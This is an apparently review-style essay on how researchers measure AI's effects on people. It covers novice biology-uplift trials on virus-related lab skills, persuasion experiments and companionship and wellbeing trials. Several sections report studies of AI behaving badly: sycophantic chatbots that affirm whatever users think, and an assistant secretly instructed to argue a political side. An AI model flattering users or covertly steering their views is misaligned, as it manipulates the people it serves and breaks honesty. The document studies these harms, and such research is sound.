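*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI and hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants used low-risk materials to work alone on five tasks that together represent skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without separate safety filters, so filtering cannot explain the result.

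The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks. Four people with AI and five without it achieved this. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also published success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
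| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main outcome. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other group, the AI group would have had the higher success rate on the main outcome, at 6.5% against 5.3%.

Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so few people succeed and luck matters a good deal. But if the tasks were unrelated, only 2.0% of people with AI and 1.2% without it would be expected to complete all three. More people did, partly because they had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, and probably also because able people tend to do well at everything. The main outcome therefore depends heavily on how a few unusually able people happened to be divided between the groups.

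Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average for all of them. This helps when a task has few successes. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79, because results from the tasks where the AI group did better raise the estimate. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but less so if it helps with cell culture and hinders cloning.

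People with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, although Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each step depends on earlier ones. If 80% of an AI group and 64% of a control group start a task, and three-quarters of those remaining in each group complete each later step, the AI group leads by 60% to 48% after one step and 45% to 36% after two, even though AI only helped people to start. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate analysis of the furthest step each person reached, where they estimate an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

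Researchers also need to define each step correctly. In the cloning task, participants first chose their materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only these 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as much as 41%. The lower figure suggests that novices mainly lacked manual skill, while the higher one suggests that bad advice from the AI played a larger part. However, the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have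 reached 41% even with the right materials.

Success at all three core tasks covers only part of what building a virus would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated each task separately, so no participant had to complete a whole project. After the trial, they also cut the yield required for virus production to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to make the original realistic. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so it should not have favoured either.

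### How hard the task should be

In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, the problem was instead that the task was too easy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned ten employees without laboratory experience to use either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet only. Three of the five people with AI completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time.

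The paper reports four successes in the AI group and three in the control group after a second attempt. But it also says that only one more person in the control group succeeded, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the scores partly reflect that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since AI has little room to help if most of the control group succeeds anyway. But the larger trial shows that completion rates are also uninformative when hardly anyone succeeds even with AI. They also recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Everyone would then start each segment on equal terms, regardless of how they did on earlier ones.

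### Answering questions on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet only and over 17% with AI. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

The study was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to do a coding task with or without AI. The other ten did all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between people, but the results on six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people. What they learned from AI on one question may have helped them on the next one without it, which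 would make AI look less useful.

The scoring rule makes the gain look larger. On three of the benchmarks, people had to pick out every true statement from a list, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Suppose a list has five statements, and AI raises the chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 75%, a ratio of 1.25. The chance of getting all five right rises from 0.6⁵, or about 8%, to 0.75⁵, or about 24%, a ratio of three. People with AI also did better when Zhang and colleagues counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gain.

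The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. They suspect that AI helped less because people only had to read the paper instead of searching for information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with AI scored 0.25. The novices' scores therefore reflect how well they used the AI as well as the AI's own ability, and a novice who accepted its answers unchanged might have scored higher. The scores don't show whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

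Answers from participants with AI were also about 38 words longer and slightly less clear, and they were 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists. These differences did not affect multiple-choice scores, but they could sway a grader who associates length and structure with expertise.

### One word for both results

Both studies fit the definition of human uplift, which specifies the comparison but not which outcome to measure. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares them and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The headline figures exaggerate this contrast, although the suggestion may be right.

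Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. The two look more alike on a common scale:

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
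| Zhang and colleagues, correct answers | 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

(Rounding explains why the table has 3.9 instead of 4.16.) In percentage points, AI helped about as much with cell culture as with the on-screen questions. Cell culture is the most favourable of the laboratory tasks, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance, so this comparison makes AI look more helpful than the other laboratory tasks would. If Hong and colleagues had made cell culture their main outcome, the same trial would have had a much more worrying headline result. They registered the three-task outcome in advance, which guards against choosing an outcome for its result, but that outcome was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit.

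It is also unclear whether the difference comes from testing people on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Participants chose materials for the cloning task on a computer, yet 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong ones. The two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same people a computer-based version and a hands-on version of each task, with and without AI.

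Both studies tested models that are now about a year and a half old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the laboratory participants, so a repeat could well find more uplift. Users may improve too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. However, participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at cell culture.

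No laboratory trial of similar size with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Many recent tests leave out the human user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether a model could predict the results of experiments and work in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. Such tests can show that models have improved since mid-2025, but not how much the improvement helps a novice.

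### Routes that a trial leaves out

The laboratory trial tested one route to harm, a novice working alone to build a virus in a well-equipped laboratory. AI might give little help with that route and still help with another kind of weapon, or help a team that includes a trained biologist. Attackers can choose whichever route AI has made easiest. If AI greatly helps with only one of four routes and researchers test one at random, they will miss the danger three times out of four.

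Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, acknowledges in a post for METR (2026) that the trial directly addressed only one such scenario. He thinks it offers some insight into others, because AI models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. This correlation justifies revising expectations a little, but similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar uplift.

Forecasters also drew limited conclusions from the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it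 unchanged and nine raised it.

Respondents gave a median risk estimate of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently expect a fivefold uplift on this outcome to roughly double the risk. These estimates are judgements, not measurements, and the original group overestimated the AI group's success rate, with a median forecast of 27%.

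### Novices or experts

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists know what to ask an AI and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit first. Experts may therefore benefit long before a trial can detect any gain among novices. Past attackers often had scientific training too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior army researcher.

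Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million novices and 100,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group wants to carry out an attack. On average, that gives 100 novice attackers and 0.1 expert attackers. If AI raised each novice attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.1, compared with only 0.02 if it raised each expert attacker's chance by 20 percentage points.

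This supports the reply, but it also exposes a weakness in novice trials, because a gain of one in a thousand could matter a great deal and no trial with 153 people could distinguish it from zero. If the gain were one in 100,000, the experts would matter more. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm. Expert trials therefore give better early warning, while novice trials are better for finding out whether AI has greatly increased the number of people who could be dangerous.

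Written tasks provide some evidence on experts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates produced better plans with its models than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Laboratory trials with experts are harder to run. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Researchers could reduce the effect of this variation by having each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order.

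Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had an hour and a half or more. The result doesn't show which group AI helps more, because no experts used AI.

### When the clock misleads

Unfinished tasks can distort average completion time, even though time seems like an objective measure. This is a risk in METR's follow-up trial. One remedy is to count each failure as the full time allowed. Say three people have 40 days to complete a task. Without AI, one finishes on day 10 and the others fail, so the average is 30 days. With AI, one finishes on day 10, another finishes on day 30, and the third fails, so the average is about 27 days.

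Hong and colleagues used such a method and found that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Because participants could choose the order of their tasks and work on several at once, the researchers treat time as a rough indicator of overall efficiency, not of speed on a single task.

AI agents, which can carry out a task on their own, make this problem worse. A programmer might have four tasks that would each take her an hour by hand. She starts four agents at nine o'clock and has four finished programs at eleven, having spent ten minutes of her own time on each. Researchers could report that AI made her half as fast, because each task took two hours from start to finish instead of one. They could also report that it made her twice as fast, because she finished all four tasks in two hours instead of four, or six times as fast, because her own work fell from 60 minutes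 per task to 10.

The right measure depends on whether researchers care about how soon a single task is ready, how much of a participant's time it takes, or how much she produces in a day. Giving all participants the same set of tasks and timing the whole set makes the groups comparable, but it hides any change in the work people choose to do. If participants choose their own tasks, a difference in average time may reflect differences in the tasks as well as the effect of the AI. Counting finished tasks has the same problem, since someone with AI may take on ten small tasks instead of one difficult one.

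### Asking people how much AI helped

Asking participants whether AI helped is cheaper than running a control group, but each participant has seen only what happened with AI or without it. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The measured difference between the groups was probably a modest benefit, which no one could have worked out from either group's opinions.

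Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to their performance. Zhang and colleagues found that when people using AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. AI somewhat improved people's judgement of their own answers, but it also made them more confident overall. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

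People may also misjudge which kind of help matters. In Zhang's study, 35% of participants rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help from AI, and only 12% chose finding errors. Yet answers written with AI contained far more corrections of major errors, and not significantly more independent explanation. An AI classified the answers for this analysis, so the contrast is tentative. Participants' accounts are more useful for learning why they ignored advice or gave up on a task, which can't be determined from a completion rate.

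## Measuring persuasion, dependence and wellbeing

Uplift studies test whether an AI helps people do dangerous things. Other trials test whether a chatbot harms its users, for example by changing their politics, making them dependent on it or leaving them lonelier. People fear these harms because they might be large and lasting, but most trials measure small changes in questionnaire answers over minutes or weeks.

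### From a changed rating to a changed mind

In a typical persuasion experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a policy, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate the policy again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used this procedure with British policies and a scale from 0 to 100. Participants exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.

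Most of this change did not last. When 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is compatible with zero.

Some of the immediate change may not be real, because participants can easily guess the purpose of such an experiment. Suppose a conversation shifts people's views by 6 points, but half of them realise that the researchers hope for a change and add another 8 points to their answers to please them. The measured effect will be 10 points. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because a control group that chatted about gardening has no reason to change its answers.

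Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to still give shifted answers months later. This supports the 1.9 points that lasted well, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was persuasion that faded and how much was politeness. AI's lead over the debaters is more reliable than either figure, because participants had much the same reason to please the researchers whoever they were talking to.

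Researchers can also measure persuasion by how much money participants give away. In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Donations are better evidence of influence than ratings on a slider, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or handing over savings. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect.

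A chatbot's effect on attitudes may not be a good guide to its effect on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the effects on opinions and on signing were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

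With so few versions to compare, the true correlations could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so the data don't show that the two effects are unrelated. A more convincing result is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament has little room to change her opinion, but the AI may still lead her to sign a petition, and an attitude scale would not detect that effect.

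### Two meanings of AI persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers pay people to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while it has a hidden political instruction. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

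For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. It could do so only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

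| | Hidden instruction | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | Eight weeks with an assistant that might raise basic income | One conversation about basic income |
| Median length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Time from argument to final survey | Up to eight weeks | Minutes |
| Change on the attitude scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
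| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The two columns estimate different things, though both could be labelled "AI persuasion". The open conversation shows how far an AI can move people who are already listening to its case. The hidden instruction shows the effect of giving people an assistant with an agenda, and that effect also depends on whether they mention money or jobs and whether the assistant takes the opportunity. Four in ten people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

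The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. So limited reach accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five must come from something else.

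The brevity of the arguments is probably part of the explanation. Timing may also have contributed, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect at its strongest, while some people had heard the hidden arguments weeks before. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the hidden instruction had so little effect. Nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

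Participants guessing the study's purpose could also have widened the gap. People in the open group answered three questions about basic income, talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them, and immediately answered the same questions again. They were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the hidden group. Recognising persuasion can make people resist it or go along with it, so the size and direction of the error are uncertain.

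A smaller experiment during the four-week introduction helps separate these explanations. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Giving people a topic to discuss therefore seems to matter a good deal, even when the assistant isn't openly campaigning. However, attitudes to social media may be easier or harder to change than attitudes to basic income.

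The 1-point estimate is the relevant one for the fear that a company will secretly add a political instruction to a popular chatbot. Its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to swing a close election. The 21-point estimate is more relevant to a campaign chatbot that gets voters to discuss an issue at length, at least if they vote soon afterwards.

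### What the companionship trials compare

Four large trials have tested whether chatbots affect people's relationships and wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran two others, one on companionship (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) and one on personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The newest trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots that readily agree with their users.

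| Trial | People and length | What researchers randomised | Amount of use | Randomised group without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 28 days | Text or one of two voices, and type of topic | At least five minutes a day, then as much as people chose | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | How strongly the AI sought a relationship, type of topic, and memory | Assigned: 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | No |
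| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, with a follow-up after two to three weeks | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Assigned: one 20-minute conversation | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | An agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Assigned: a conversation every other day | Yes |

Like the Limbic Care trial, three of these trials had no untreated group, which limits what they can show. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

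A chatbot can also help people without making them feel better than they did at the start. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for American students, distinguishes raising wellbeing from preventing a decline. If students' mood usually drops by 10 points before exams and an app halves the drop, a before-and-after comparison will make the app look harmful.

The choice of comparison condition matters as much here as in trials of therapy chatbots against waiting lists. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. But in another study, texting an AI every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned student or other peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

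### Hours that people chose for themselves

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness with eight questions scored from 1 to 4, and used similar questionnaires for socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. They call the link with usage a correlation in their abstract, but one of their headings is "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people". The trial cannot support the causal claim in that heading, because they randomised the type of chatbot and topic but let people choose how long to talk. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

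Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. In a group of 100 people, 20 go through a break-up in the second week. Their loneliness rises from 2.2 to 2.8, and they start talking to the chatbot for ten minutes a day. The other 80 stay at 2.2 and talk for four minutes a day. At the end, the heavy users are 0.6 points lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started at 2.2. Random assignment spreads break-ups evenly between the text and voice groups, but not between heavy and light users.

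The same problem affects the trial's comparison of text and voice. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent, but only after Fang and colleagues adjusted for minutes of use, which the type of chatbot had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the more expressive voice. Six minutes was typical for voice, so someone who typed for that long was unusually keen. If lonely people tend to be keener, voice users will look less lonely than text users with the same minutes, even if voice makes no difference. Comparing everyone assigned to each type, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid this.

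To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use the chatbot, for instance by asking some to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty. Treating assignment to voice as a random push towards heavier use, as the correction for contamination would, does not work here because speaking to a chatbot may affect loneliness apart from how long people use it.

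### How close the scales come to dependence

Kirk and colleagues controlled the amount of use much more tightly. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned people to talk to one of them about either personal matters or politics. The warm versions' replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experiences.

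Dependence is worrying when people keep using something even though it harms them or crowds out the rest of their lives. This trial measured attachment mainly by how much people agreed with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A warm AI did increase this mild feeling, by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with a cold one. Sadness also rose over the month, but mostly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. The statement may have meant something different to people by then, which is the same invariance problem that arises with trust questionnaires.

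The researchers also classified 23% of people as showing signs of dependence forming, because their sadness at stopping rose while their liking for the AI fell. About a quarter of people would have shown this combination if both ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. The comparison between groups is more informative, with one more person showing the pattern for every 23 given a warm AI instead of a cold one.

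At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. This measures behaviour, so it avoids some weaknesses of self-reports, but it may capture politeness. The share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation in a separate study of 1,506 people, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

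For wellbeing, the researchers combined established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The estimated difference in emotional health between people who used a warm AI and those who used a cold one was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average differences after a month. People who talked about personal matters finished 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics. This could mean that the personal conversations did slight harm or that the political ones did some good. A randomised group with no AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

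### Following advice and wanting agreement

In the advice trial, 76% of people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 60% said they had followed advice from a chat about hobbies, so the effect of the personal conversation is 16 percentage points. However, the two groups received different kinds of advice, and trying a new recipe is easier than asking for a pay rise. The comparison also relies on people's own accounts of what they did, and some would have done it without the advice.

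Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but wellbeing did not differ between the groups two to three weeks later. Advice may have made no lasting difference, or both kinds of conversation may have helped equally. The trial provides little evidence about bad advice, because a filter replaced any seemingly harmful reply before participants saw it. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply.

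Harm from an AI's agreement is harder to recognise because people enjoy being agreed with. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of AI, 55% preferred the sycophantic one, which affirmed whatever they thought. In the three-week trial, people with this AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent just as much time with other people, so the trial found no sign that they were withdrawing from their relationships.

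The researchers suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends did, which accounted for 41% of the effect in a statistical model. That explanation has the same weakness as the link between minutes and loneliness, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel understood. A person who quarrels with her friends in the second week may feel both less understood and less satisfied, whatever the AI does.

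Trials can also use "sycophantic" to describe different treatments. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) treats sycophancy as a mixture of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Ibrahim's trial kept the instructions about tone the same and varied only how the AI responded to people's views. If a trial also made the AI gush, it might find a larger effect, or the gushing might put people off. Some other findings concern only what people intend to do. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to behave considerately.

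### Harms that build up

Ibrahim and other colleagues had earlier made the case for long trials in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). They argue that some harms emerge only through sustained use, so existing evaluations systematically miss them. This is an argument about construct validity, because dependence is a pattern of behaviour over time and a test that lasts one afternoon cannot represent it well.

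The companionship trial provides some of the best evidence that single-session measurements can mislead. In the first conversation, people found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Measuring only the first session would have greatly overestimated the warm AI's lasting appeal. It would also have missed an effect of repeated use, since a month with a warm AI increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, while one conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

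Some effects do not grow over time, though. In Ibrahim's trial, the shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted, and the only conversation rating that rose was how well people felt the AI understood them. Velez and colleagues found no clear increase in persuasion from week to week. One-off tests are still suitable for some questions, such as whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, but researchers need long trials when the harm is a habit or a gradual change.

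Long trials lose participants. About 95% returned after two to three weeks in the advice trial, 91% of those who started finished the four weeks of the companionship trial, and 81% answered the final survey after eight weeks of hidden persuasion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of people who use the companion service Character.AI, retained only 37% after about a year. Payment and workload differed between the trials, so time alone doesn't explain the decline. If the people whom a chatbot harms most are the most likely to stop answering surveys, a year-long trial could make the same chatbot look safer than a month-long trial would. A commercial model is also likely to change during a year.

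Ethics limits these trials more than anything else. Researchers cannot give people a chatbot to try to make them dependent on it, so they recruit from the general population, keep the conversations short and step in when something looks dangerous. Participants in the companionship trial had a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers. These precautions are right, but they make a finding of little or no harm less informative about vulnerable people who talk to an unfiltered companion for hours every night. Severe harm may also be too rare to appear in a trial. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, there would most likely be none in a month-long trial with 2,000 users.

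Researchers could instead recruit people who already use a companion heavily and ask a random half of them to cut down for a month. This would vary the hours of use without exposing anyone to more risk from the chatbot, and would include the people who cause most concern. The most attached users might refuse to take part, as many programmers refused to work without AI, and some who agreed might find the separation painful. Researchers would need to follow participants beyond the first few days, because early distress from cutting down could be mistaken for evidence that the chatbot had been benefiting them.

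## Sample size, flexible analysis and closed data

A trial can make the right comparison with a good measure and still be too small to give a clear answer. Researchers can also analyse its data in dozens of ways, and readers who cannot see the data can't tell how many the researchers tried. Jason Collins thinks these faults are so common in research on human-AI interaction that its findings deserve little weight until other researchers replicate them.

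### One reader's complaint

Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experimental papers while looking for ways to improve financial decisions. Collins found weak theory, small samples, many possible analyses of the same data, and almost no preregistration (publicly committing to hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data). Fewer than 10% of the papers had open data. When Collins emailed authors to ask for their data and materials, about 20%, typically in economics, management and business schools, sent them within a day. Most of the others never replied.

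Collins compares the field to psychology before its replication crisis. In 2015 a large project repeated published psychology experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 97% of the original studies found statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, and that the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

This is one person's account. Collins doesn't list the papers or give a rule for deciding which samples were too small, and someone looking for practical ideas doesn't read a random selection. But some of the claims are specific enough to check against systematic audits. Most of these audits cover CHI, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction, so they include much work unrelated to AI.

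The audits support Collins on preregistration. *Apéritif*, a paper about software for writing preregistrations, found that only 32 of 2,874 CHI papers from 2018 to 2021 (1.1%) linked to one. That figure is a little unfair because many CHI papers report interviews or exploratory work with no hypothesis to register. *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) examined 118 papers from 2017 and 127 from 2022, and classed only about a fifth as testing hypotheses. If that share holds for all 2,874 papers, at most about 5% of those that tested hypotheses linked to a preregistration, which is still very low.

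Collins saw no trend in the right direction, but sharing has increased. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with any extra material, including appendices and interview questions as well as data, rose from 27% in 2017 to 62% in 2022. They also cite *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey in which about 40% of responding authors from 2018 and 2019 said they had shared some data and 21% said they had shared raw data. Only 34% of those surveyed responded, and people who share their data were probably more likely to respond. Authors share code less often. *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites estimates that between 2% and 3.5% of CHI authors release their code as open source.

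Sharing data and code does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun the analysis of every CHI paper that shared both its study data and code. The team fully reproduced 49% of the papers.

Repeating a study with new participants is rarer still. Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, found that 3% of 891 papers reported an attempt. Those attempts usually confirmed the earlier finding, but the researchers who made them rarely compared effect sizes. Collins doesn't expect a wave of failed replications, because many experiments use custom software that is too expensive to rebuild. That may change, because AI coding tools should make rebuilding far cheaper. *Revibing Code from Papers* proposes rebuilding such software from the published description.

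The complaint about weak theory is harder to check, but it has support in research on trust, where most of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed never defined the term. Whether the samples are too small depends on the size of the effects researchers hope to find.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. By convention, they call a result significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect.

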